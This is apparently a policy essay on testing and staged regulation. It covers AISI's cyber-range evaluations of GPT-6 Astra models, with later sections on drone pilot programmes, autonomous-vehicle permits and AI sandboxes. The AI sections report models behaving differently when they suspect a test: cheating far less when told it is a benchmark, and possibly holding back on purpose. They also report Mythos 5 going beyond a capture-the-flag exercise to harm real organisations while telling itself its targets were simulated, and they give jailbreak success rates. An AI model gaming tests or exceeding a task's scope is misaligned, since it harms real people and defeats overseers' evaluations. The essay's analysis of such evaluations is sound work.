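An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models did original security research during their runs, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

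Several conditions affect what these results mean. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions. The network had automated security controls, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. The models started without login details, but a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no access to the internet.

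OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model, and that it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers its result to support the rating. The range is directly relevant to the second criterion, but a test on a single simulated company cannot show that the model meets the first.

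### The gap between the test and the world

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report uses the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how a model performs in tests and what it does in use. Results from Zero Energy could overstate or understate what a model would achieve in a real attack. A real company might have spotted the intruder on the first day, but a real attacker could have given the model internet access, a bigger budget and help when it got stuck. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and says even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

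The range is a weaker simulation than an encounter model. Its designers had no equivalent of a radar archive from which to sample networks, so they relied on experts' judgement of what a well-defended company looks like. Nobody can ethically arrange attacks on real companies to check whether scores on the range match success against them. However, AISI has been unusually clear about the conditions under which its result holds.

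There is also no human baseline. Some news coverage compared the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months that people had spent building the range. As Thesis9 notes, building a test is a different task from passing it. Scores from a team of professional attackers on the same network, with the same head start, would be a much more useful comparison.

AISI plans to separate the two questions that the configuration error mixed together by giving the next version one starting point outside the network and another inside it. This change does not address the lack of defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations include defenders who respond to the attack, since passive targets may soon become so easy that the tests no longer distinguish between models.

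Testers can also use real targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty are at best a rough guide to which challenges a model can solve.

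Tests of defensive work can be more realistic because a system's owner can agree to them. In a two-week exercise, AISI had models search a staging copy of its own research platform for mistakes. The models found several real ones, including a fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre, describes a series of sessions in which officials used frontier models to scan the government's public code. The stated reason was that tests in synthetic environments provide only a limited understanding of real use.

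### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may work out that it is being evaluated, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

That number is easy to overinterpret, because a model can consider the possibility, dismiss it and carry on as before. Regulators need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. It found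 strong signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the figure does not show whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

A simple experiment can measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous author peralice put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, which covers one blatant temptation, and calls it very tentative. Such measurements are expensive, which is why peralice tested only one added sentence.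 Still, the design is sound, and a regulator could ask developers to pay to repeat the experiment across many environments. The 34% figure might understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, since the model may sometimes have suspected a test without being told.

### Why capability is the stronger evidence

A model cannot fake the ability to take over a network, so one that succeeds in a test has that ability, even if it suspected it was being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Showing with the same confidence that a harm occurs less than once in a million uses would still take three million runs without that harm, even if the model never suspected a test.

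Clean runs are weaker evidence of safety when a model suspects it is being tested. A dangerous model might misbehave 20% of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, 14 clean runs would be enough to rule it out at the usual 5% level. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, it would misbehave in only 0.8% of runs, and the tester would need 373 clean runs. If it always suspected a test, no number of clean runs would be enough. This is a worst case, and AISI's 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model, but a tester with only clean runs could not rule that out.

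A model's success on a range is strong evidence of danger, but a failure is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may have given the model too little time or poor tools, or it may have held back on purpose.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, but a model that believes everyone around it is simulated may act as people do in video games. Its conduct may then be weak evidence of how it would treat real people. AISI had reason to examine this after its own testing went wrong in the summer of 2026. It had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

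Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since the people the model affected in the original test were real and it had convinced itself that they weren't.

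Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More good results on the same test cannot settle the disagreement, because either cause would produce them.

In its documentation for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness significant and adds that the model does not always put its suspicions into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes. After the disclosure of incidents in cyber evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also trains for what cheema calls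 *evaluation invariance*. Its published principles allow Claude to remark that it may be in a test, but ask it to behave as if the consequences could be real. If that training worked completely, a model's suspicions would not make test results less reliable, but testers would have to rely on more tests to check that it had worked.

Capability is a limited basis for rules because it shows what could happen if somebody removed or evaded the safeguards, but not how likely that is. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, somebody who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. OpenAI responds that refusals are one of several layers of protection.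 It also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and a test of refusals alone doesn't measure the effect of those steps.

Regulators can therefore best use a capability result to decide when safeguards become compulsory. They could also use it to decide how securely a company must hold a model during development. Neither decision requires a forecast of how many attacks will occur. The security question had already become urgent when the AI platform Hugging Face was breached during an OpenAI evaluation.

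### Who decides whether a test happens

Aviation authorities and the FDA can refuse approval to an applicant that does not supply the simulations they want. AISI has no such power, and it tests models before release when developers give it access. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. AISI published its account two weeks later. It may have told OpenAI more in private, but the decision to release the model was OpenAI's.

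Outside testers also depend on developers for information. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, using ordinary access through Anthropic's programming interface and some information from the company. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses these terms at the top of the page, so readers can allow for them, but a drug company would not normally get to edit the FDA's review of its trial.

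Developers can also decline to give testers access to a model before release. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI did get an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, and the 96% finding comes from its test of that version.

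## Pilot zones and test sites

AISI has to ask AI developers for access to their models. The FAA is in a stronger position because it controls the airspace that drone companies want to use, so it can offer them permission to fly in return for data. A pilot zone organises this exchange, and the participants' reports are meant to help the regulator write a rule for everyone else. It also tests drones in real weather, with real radio interference and passing aircraft, which a simulation cannot do.

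The FAA has run three programmes of this kind. Flight counts for the first come from *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Counts for the other two come from the FAA's *IPP Final Report* (2021) and *BEYOND*.

| Programme | Period counted | Lead participants | Flights recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sites | April 2015 to December 2018 | 7 | 14,917 |
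| Integration Pilot Program | May 2018 to October 2020 | 9 | More than 21,000 |
| BEYOND, Phase 1 | October 2020 to 2024 | 8 | 70,563 |

The total is more than 100,000 flights. By the rule of three, 100,000 flights without a collision would put the upper bound on the collision rate at about one in 33,000 flights, with 95% confidence. That bound would apply only if the flights resembled the ones the new rule would allow, and most of them did not.

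### The test sites

Congress ordered the FAA in 2012 to set up six drone test sites, and the FAA added a seventh in 2016. Each belongs to a public body, such as a university or a state agency, and has standing permission for flights that the general rules forbid. Companies pay to fly under that permission, which can be quicker than applying for their own. They have tested radio links, sensors that detect other aircraft, and defences against hackers. For each flight under its permission, the site had to send the FAA a record that included the flight's duration, whether it was complex (for example, beyond the operator's sight), and whether there was an accident.

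The FAA had planned to start analysing these records by September 2016 and to share the trends it found. Three years later, GAO found that the agency still had no plan for the analysis. Officials said they had concentrated on what the 2012 law required, which was to establish the sites, set their operating requirements and send Congress a final report when the programme ended. The report was originally due in 2017, but Congress kept extending the programme, and officials did not intend to publish the report.

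GAO found only a few cases in which test-site data directly informed the FAA's work. One was a noise standard, but its data came from a separate research project at a site rather than from the flight records. GAO suggested that analysts could use the flight records to compare accidents and lost radio links by time of day and drone model, to see which conditions or models were riskier.

The records had weaknesses that a plan alone could not fix. After Part 107 took effect in August 2016, many simple flights no longer needed a site's special permission, and sites did not have to record them. This is partly why the annual count fell from 6,008 in 2016 to 2,788 in 2018. The flights still recorded were probably harder on average, so accidents per recorded flight could have risen only because the easy flights were no longer counted.

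Funding also limited what the FAA could learn from the sites. The agency did not fund their general operations, and officials told GAO that federal spending law prevented it from directing the research or obtaining the results without paying for it. The FAA could require basic operating and safety data, but not whatever else a private customer had learned. A company testing a collision-avoidance sensor might therefore have to report that a flight took place without an accident, but not how often the sensor had missed an approaching aircraft.

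The FAA only partly accepted GAO's recommendation to write an analysis plan, because it doubted that the sites could supply all the data it needed. But it issued a plan in September 2020 that set out how analysts would study the records and which questions they would try to answer. GAO then marked the recommendation as implemented and said the agency "should now be better poised to use the data". GAO's account of the closure does not name any rule that changed because of the analysis, but GAO had recommended only a plan, which is a low bar for success.

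The sites influenced some decisions less formally. In 2015 the FAA let them fly small drones up to 200 feet almost anywhere in the country, and it later raised the limit to the top of uncontrolled airspace, generally 1,200 feet. Officials told GAO that the sites had kept these flights acceptably safe, and that this made the agency confident enough to give other operators more flexible permissions.

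Individual companies also used the sites to build a case for approval. One insurer worked with the Virginia site for more than a year, running dozens of experiments on risks such as a drone losing power over a house. In November 2018 the FAA let the insurer fly drones over people and beyond the operator's sight to inspect damaged property in sparsely populated areas nationwide. The experiments were useful for that decision because the insurer had designed them to inform it, unlike the 14,917 flight records, which nobody had designed with a decision in mind.

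### The Integration Pilot Program

The Integration Pilot Program began with a presidential memorandum in October 2017. It put states, cities and tribes in charge of local drone projects, with companies as partners. The government chose ten lead participants, but a mosquito control district in Florida withdrew for lack of money. The other nine covered 36 operating environments, and their projects ranged from carrying medical specimens in North Carolina to rebaiting feral hog traps on Choctaw land in Oklahoma.

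The FAA called its method "operations first". It used waivers and exemptions to allow the flights under existing law, and planned to turn what it learned into permanent rules. This was a direct attempt to solve the evidence bootstrapping problem. Under the programme, the FAA issued its first two air carrier certificates for drone delivery, tested a new procedure for assessing the risks of drone flights, and gathered data for a method of certifying drones based on their demonstrated durability and reliability. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the programme also directly informed the 2021 rule on flights over people.

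In April 2022 the Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded that the results had not fully met the expectations of industry and participants, and that problems with planning, data requirements and the FAA's organisation had held the programme back. Proposals had to pass through several poorly coordinated parts of the agency, and staff turnover added to participants' frustration. The Inspector General was unsure when the FAA and industry would be ready for economically viable flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) across the country.

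The auditors had already criticised the FAA's collection of drone data in *FAA Oversight of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), before the test sites logged any flights in the period GAO examined.

The FAA partly agreed with the diagnosis. Its final report says that to gather the data it needs for policymaking, the agency must tell waiver applicants plainly what level of safety it expects. Applicants who have to guess will measure different things in different ways, and the results will be hard to combine. The National Academies committee had made a similar point about unexplained refusals three years earlier.

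The same report found that operators had to build a new safety case for each place where they flew. That is a sensible precaution, but it also shows that one zone's record proved little about the next. A hundred safe deliveries over farmland in one state do not show whether deliveries near a busy heliport in another would be safe. To generalise, the FAA would have needed to know which differences between places mattered, such as the density of low-flying aircraft, and to record them the same way everywhere.

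### BEYOND and the visual observers

BEYOND began the day after the pilot programme ended, with eight of the nine lead participants. Its aims included flying under established rules instead of waivers and collecting data for performance-based standards. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the Inspector General, in a June 2025 audit of BEYOND, counted more than 66,000 flights, of which more than 44,000 went beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA's final count for the phase is higher, at 70,563 flights, of which 48,383 were BVLOS.

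Fewer than 763 of the audit's 44,000 BVLOS flights, or under 2%, took place without a *visual observer*, a person along the route who watches the sky and warns the pilot of other aircraft. A flight with an observer is still BVLOS because the pilot cannot see the drone, but the observer does the job that makes such flights difficult. Operators want to replace observers with sensors and software, since a delivery service that has to post people along its routes will struggle to make money. A general BVLOS rule is valuable mainly if it allows flights without observers.

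Flights with observers can still show how often motors fail, radio links drop out or drones drift off course. But they provide little evidence of whether the equipment would have avoided another aircraft by itself. Suppose a crewed aircraft comes dangerously close on one flight in 1,000. The 44,000 flights would then include about 44 such encounters, nearly all with an observer present. The 763 flights without observers would probably include one or none. Even if all 763 ended safely, the collision rate could still be as high as about one in 250 flights, by the rule of three. At that upper limit, a company making 1,000 deliveries a day would have about four collisions a day.

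The FAA had good reasons to require observers, since nobody had shown that the equipment could replace them. But the observers who made the flights acceptable also removed most of what anyone could have learned from them. A drug trial has a similar problem if every patient is already taking an effective older drug, because the patients may stay well even if the new drug does nothing.

Researchers could still have tested the equipment with observers present by recording when the observer first saw each approaching aircraft and when the equipment first detected it. Suppose the equipment had detected the aircraft first in 43 of 44 encounters and missed it entirely in the other. The FAA would then have had a direct measure of the equipment's performance without putting anyone at extra risk. Even a large count of completed flights cannot provide that measure.

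The programme did try to move participants away from using observers. One performance target was to complete eight BVLOS flights without an observer in a month and then increase that number. According to McNabb, three of the eight lead participants partly met it, and only one went on to achieve scalable flights without observers. Participants met or exceeded only one of the six operational targets. Half said the targets did not suit their operations, and all blamed missing technology, especially the traffic-management systems that would let drones share airspace.

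Two of the eight participants made 95% of the flights. The other six made about 2,200 between them, or fewer than 400 each on average. When thousands of flights cover the same few routes with the same equipment, each adds less information than a flight somewhere new, as with the families of near-identical AI prompts described earlier. The auditors also noted that BEYOND had no way to replace participants who dropped out or to add new ones in other kinds of terrain.

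Some of the records were wrong. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* describes an operator whose BVLOS flights were recorded in the FAA's data as having an observer, although the operator told the auditors they had none. The figure of 763 may therefore be too low. This error, in data that staff entered by hand, affected the variable that mattered most to the rule. The auditors also found conflicting flight totals for another operator, and operators listed under the wrong programme.

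Finally, the audit found that the FAA collected and shared the programme's data but did not use comprehensive data to inform rulemaking. Different offices held separate records, which made it hard to study trends across programmes. The agency had also stopped collecting data on economic benefits and local communities' views, although both were among BEYOND's goals, because its rulemaking team decided it no longer needed the data. That choice is defensible if the rule concerns only safety, but it left the FAA with less evidence on whether the benefits of drone flights justify their risks to people on the ground.

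BEYOND's data covered both accidents (the outcome) and flights (the exposure). However, the data included no comparison for the equipment and were reported inconsistently, and the audit found that they were only weakly linked to the rule they were meant to inform.

### What the waivers taught

The Department of Transportation gave a more favourable account when it announced the programme's second phase. *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) states that Phase 1 produced "critical real-world operational and safety data" that informed the coming BVLOS rule, but does not specify which data shaped which provision. This account could still be consistent with the audit, because regulators can learn from approving individual flights even if nobody analyses the flight records as a whole.

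The FAA's list of accomplishments shows how this worked. At Memphis airport, FedEx first flew drones beyond the pilot's sight in October 2022, with observers. It flew without observers in August 2023, and by February 2024 it had completed the eight flights that BEYOND called for. The Choctaw Nation began with ground radar and a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast. It later won a waiver based mainly on *shielding*, flying so close to structures that crewed aircraft are unlikely to be there.

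Each waiver required the FAA to decide what could replace an observer, and agency staff could then reuse that decision. Iris Automation, which makes collision-avoidance systems, gained approvals in Nevada under BEYOND and drew on that experience to help a police department in Texas and a pipeline inspector near Pittsburgh. The FAA also authorised the Kansas partner Hylio to have one pilot fly three heavy agricultural drones at once at night without an observer, and this authorisation became the agency's standard template for similar permissions. Hylio's drones stayed within the pilot's sight, however, so the flights did not establish what could replace an observer in BVLOS operations.

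Virginia Tech, another participant, used its experience to develop a test of how badly a falling drone would injure someone. The 2021 rule on flights over people required manufacturers to show that such injuries would not be too severe, and the university's method for showing this was the first the FAA accepted. Three drone models passed in October 2022. Because the rule required evidence specifically about injuries, the university needed to crash drones in controlled conditions rather than fly thousands of routine trips.

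The most important contribution to Part 108 probably came from North Texas, though the flight counts did not capture most of it. In July 2024 the FAA for the first time allowed several operators to fly commercial drones beyond visual line of sight in the same airspace. The operators relied on companies that exchange flight plans between them, so that software can find and change conflicting routes before take-off. No regulation existed for certifying these companies, so the FAA assessed them through an interim procedure, under which it had issued its first acceptance that May. The FAA told the auditors that it expected to write permanent certification rules based on industry standards.

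The August 2025 proposal did that in a companion set of rules called Part 146. It also made special provision for flights like the Choctaw Nation's, which stay close to structures. The pilot programs may not have caused these provisions, since industry committees had been discussing both ideas for years. But the FAA had applied them to real operators before proposing them for everyone.

Exchanging flight plans keeps participating drones away from each other, but it does not reveal a crop duster or a helicopter whose pilot has filed no plan and broadcasts no position. Observers on other flights had been watching for such aircraft, and the work in North Texas left the problem of detecting them mostly unsolved.

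Operators also got permission faster. McNabb reports that the FAA's approvals for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, and that the wait for a drone delivery company's air carrier certificate fell from an average of two and a half years to six to eight months. Faster approval helps operators and suggests that officials had a better idea of what to look for, but it does not show that the approved flights were safe.

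The United Kingdom is a smaller example with a clearer link to policy. DroneXL (2026) reported in June that the Civil Aviation Authority had logged 1,672 BVLOS flights, about a thirtieth of BEYOND's total. The authority was using that dataset to develop policy on how aircraft signal their positions electronically, how drones detect and avoid other aircraft, and how pilots keep a radio link with their drones. It had therefore named the questions that its data should help answer. These policies are still concepts rather than final rules, so the comparison does not show that regulators learned more from the British flights.

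### Part 108 and the second phase of BEYOND

The FAA published the Part 108 proposal almost a year late. The final rule was still under review in early December 2026, so operators generally needed a waiver or an exemption to fly drones beyond visual line of sight.

The dispute over right of way concerns crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, the kind BEYOND produced the least information about. Ryan explains that under the proposal, these aircraft would keep their priority over drones near airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the proposal would reduce the need to prove that drones can detect these aircraft, and would shift part of the task of detection to the aircraft's pilots, who may find a small drone very hard to see. Regulators could use a pilot zone to measure how often pilots see a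 drone in time.

The FAA thinks that drones and other aircraft will eventually need two-way communication, which existing position broadcasts do not provide. In a 2026 report, GAO found that the FAA had not set out who should do what, or by when, to develop the technology. GAO's recommendation that the FAA develop a comprehensive strategy for integrating drones was also still open in March 2026.

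The second phase of BEYOND could fill some of these gaps. In August 2026 the Department of Transportation announced that the FAA would choose up to eight more lead participants, doubling the programme's size. Daleo reports that the new phase will cover flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, and will change the performance targets. More participants should reduce the dependence on two operators if the new ones conduct flights.

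The FAA is recruiting participants after it has already drafted the rule, which is awkward timing. This is less of a problem if the agency treats Part 108 as a first version and uses BEYOND to test what the rule leaves out. The Inspector General's seven recommendations would help. They include keeping all BVLOS flight data in a single searchable store, checking the data's accuracy, and telling participants clearly how the FAA uses what they report. The FAA accepted all seven and told the auditors that it planned to carry them out by 31 May 2026.

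The agency will also have to decide which flights to collect data on. The FAA justifies its own data collection by saying that the data indicate whether BVLOS flights are safe, viable and suitable for wider areas. It collects them from holders of air carrier certificates and several kinds of exemption or authorisation, but from holders of ordinary Part 107 waivers only if it considers the waiver medium or high risk. This reduces paperwork, but if the FAA wrongly classes a type of flight as low risk, these data will not reveal the mistake, and the agency will have to rely on accident reports.

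### Beijing's automated-driving zone

China has used pilot zones for automated cars on a larger scale. Beijing opened its High-Level Autonomous Driving Demonstration Zone in the southern district of Yizhuang in 2020. The city fitted junctions with cameras, radar and communications equipment that can send cars information about traffic they cannot see. It then enlarged the zone in stages, from a few streets to a planned area of about 600 square kilometres.

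By the end of 2024, more than 30 companies had received permission to test in Beijing's pilot zone, and their vehicles had driven about 32 million kilometres (20 million miles). That December, Beijing's legislature passed a regulation on autonomous vehicles, which took effect on 1 April 2025. It covers private cars as well as buses and taxis, and sets out how a company moves from road tests to demonstrations with passengers or goods and then to trial commercial use. The zone had already been using much the same sequence, so, unlike the American drone programmes, it led fairly directly to a general local rule.

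The data did not necessarily justify the rule. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, twenty million miles is more than enough to compare an automated car's rate of reported crashes or injuries with a human driver's, but less than a tenth of the distance needed to draw useful conclusions about deaths, even if nobody had died. The total also combines miles from dozens of companies with different software, and many of their cars carried a safety driver for part of that distance. Like an observer in the drone programmes, a safety driver can prevent a crash that would have revealed a fault.

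A regulator could use the mileage as evidence only with crash and intervention counts for each company and software version, and a human crash rate for the same streets. But the city's headline figures cover mileage, permits and fleet size. Unlike most of China, the zone also has equipment at its junctions, so a car that relies on it might do worse elsewhere. Beijing can deal with that by limiting the rule to similar roads, but another city that copied the rule would need its own evidence.

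### Sandboxes for AI

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox at national level, alone or jointly with other states. A developer agrees a plan with the authority, builds and tests its system for a limited time, and receives advice on complying with the law. If the developer follows the plan and the advice in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act, although it remains liable for harm to other people. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what happened and what the authority learned.

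These sandboxes were originally due to open by 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone the deadline to 2 August 2027. Many sandboxes will therefore produce their first evidence after lawmakers have finished the current round of changes to the Act.

Spain started early, setting up a trial sandbox by decree in 2023. In 2025 it chose 12 high-risk AI systems to take part, in fields such as health care, employment and essential services. The main published output has been 16 guides to complying with the Act, on subjects such as human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. The guides should help small companies in particular, but they explain existing duties without changing them.

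In its drone pilot program, the FAA relaxed a restriction to find out whether it was necessary, whereas a company in an AI Act sandbox mostly learns how to satisfy requirements legislators have already written. The Act does list "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the sandboxes' aims, and exit reports could serve that aim if they recorded failures, the amount of use and the performance of whatever the AI system replaced. A report that records only whether the developer met its obligations would not help anyone judge whether those obligations reduce harm.

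In 2024, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched the AI Airlock, a narrower sandbox for AI products that count as medical devices. The agency picks products that raise a difficult regulatory question and works on that question with the developer, hospitals and other experts. It does not approve products through the sandbox, and they still have to meet the usual requirements before sale.

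The MHRA selected five technologies for the first round in December 2024. One, from Philips, used a language model to summarise radiology reports, which raised the question of how to test for invented or missing findings. Another predicted the course of a lung disease, and the question was how much explanation doctors need to use such a prediction safely. A third monitored the performance of other AI products in hospitals after installation. The agency published a report on the pilot in 2025 and chose seven more technologies for a second round.

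The Airlock's tests resemble those at Virginia Tech, which examined what evidence would show that a drone was safe enough to fly over people. If the MHRA can settle how a developer should measure invented findings in radiology summaries, every later applicant can use the same method, and the agency can compare the results. The tests are not meant to measure how often medical AI harms patients, and a dozen products would be too few to do so.

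So far the Airlock has published findings and recommendations, not new legal requirements. The MHRA has passed them to a national commission it set up in 2025 to advise on rules for AI in health care.

Both kinds of sandbox require knowing who is using the product and for what. That is fairly easy for a radiology tool in a few hospitals, or for the AI prescribing services that Utah allows in its pilots. A developer could create something similar for a frontier model by limiting access to selected users, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But the boundary would then be set by accounts and contracts instead of streets or airspace, and the regulator would depend on the developer to report what happened inside it.

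## Staged permits: widening permission as evidence arrives

A staged permit restricts how much people may use a technology, or how little they may supervise it, rather than where they may use it, as most pilot zones do. Regulators loosen these restrictions as evidence arrives.

A complete staged permit has five parts:

- an *entry condition*, which the applicant must meet before any outsider is at risk
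- an *exposure cap*, such as a maximum number of patients, cars or users
- *required evidence*, which the permit holder must record and report during the stage
- a *promotion rule*, which states what result will open the next stage
- a *power to step back*, which lets the regulator tighten the limits again or end the permit

The phases of drug trials have all five, but many other staged permits lack a clear promotion rule.

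### Why the promotion rule has to come first

Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe for 500 patients while doctors count its serious errors. The regulator announces beforehand that it will widen the permit if they find no more than two. This test separates good systems from bad ones fairly well. A system that makes a serious error with 0.2% of patients has a 92% chance of passing. At an error rate of 1% the chance is 12%, and at 2% it is 0.3%.

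Now suppose the regulator announces nothing, and the doctors find four errors. The company can argue that four is a small number or that two of them involved an unusual drug, while critics can argue that even one would have been too many. If the regulator would have made the same decision after any likely result, the stage had no value of information, even if the doctors counted carefully.

Without a rule, a company can also apply when its results happen to look good. A system with a 2% error rate has only a 13% chance of treating 100 patients without a serious error. But if the company can treat up to ten batches of 100 and apply after the first one without a serious error, its chance of getting such a batch rises to 76%. The rule should therefore set the number of patients as well as the number of errors.

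The regulator also has to decide how much larger to make the next stage. If one stage passes without harm and the next has k times as many cases, the rule of three implies that the next could still cause 3k harms on average. A tenfold increase could cause 30 harms, which might be tolerable if they are mild rashes but not if they are deaths.

### California's permits for automated cars

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three autonomous vehicle permits: one for testing with a driver in the car, one for testing without a driver, and one for deployment, which allows a company to sell rides or cars to the public. In June 2026, 36 companies could test with a driver and six had received a driverless testing permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Until the 2026 rules,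 companies did not have to obtain the permits in order, according to the same paper.

To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which grants permission in stages. Companies can charge fares under its deployment permits but not under its pilot permits, and both types come in versions with and without a driver. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules leave these permits unchanged. With two agencies, a company can advance with one while it is in trouble with the other. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, to run a paid service at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency vehicles, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine, and the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

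The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the final text of the 2026 rules, sets minimum test distances. Before a company can deploy ordinary driverless cars, it must test them for 50,000 miles without a driver. It must first complete 50,000 miles with a driver, which brings the total to at least 100,000 miles, as Inside Global Tech notes. Heavy lorries need a million miles in total.

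Driving these distances can expose gross faults but provides little evidence of safety. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a reported crash, its crash rate could still be about 32 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Even after a million miles without one, its rate could be 1.6 times the human rate.

The promotion decision depends on a *safety case*, the company's structured argument that its system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". The California DMV can consult outside experts and ask for more information. But the company initially submits only a description of its evidence, because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous", according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV has not said what crash rate would be unreasonable. A numerical limit would be hard to apply to a newcomer with 100,000 miles, but Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in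 California between 2023 and September 2025. For a fleet of that size, the state could require crashes or injuries to stay below a set limit before allowing further expansion.

After deployment, seven kinds of change require a new application, including operating in a new area, running longer hours or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Most companies must then drive another 25,000 test miles and update the safety case. The list doesn't include a larger fleet or new software, so a company could grow from 100 cars to 10,000 without a new application, although the DMV can order it to shrink its fleet if it sees a problem.

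### What disengagement reports measured

For about a decade, the best-known evidence from California's testing stages was the annual disengagement report. Companies counted how often the technology failed and the car left autonomous mode, or the test driver had to take over for safety. They also reported their test miles, so journalists could rank them by miles per disengagement.

The ranking meant little because each company decided which takeovers were necessary for safety. Apple, for example, counted every disengagement until mid-2018 and recorded about three per mile. It then counted only "important" ones and reported 28 in roughly 56,000 miles. The cars may also have improved, but no plausible improvement could explain such a large drop within months.

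Companies also tested in different places. A driver has fewer reasons to intervene on an empty suburban road than in central San Francisco, so a company could improve its figures by choosing easier roads. Companies also did not have to send the DMV disengagement reports for deployment, the stage with the most exposure, and the department learned of many stranded cars from news reports and social media.

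The 2026 rules ended disengagement reports, which the DMV said did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report their mileage at every stage, along with crashes and three other kinds of event.

| Event | What counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Long stops after which the car moves off by itself |
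| Hard braking (testing only) | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Hard braking on slower city streets |
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Bad decisions that the company does not class as malfunctions |

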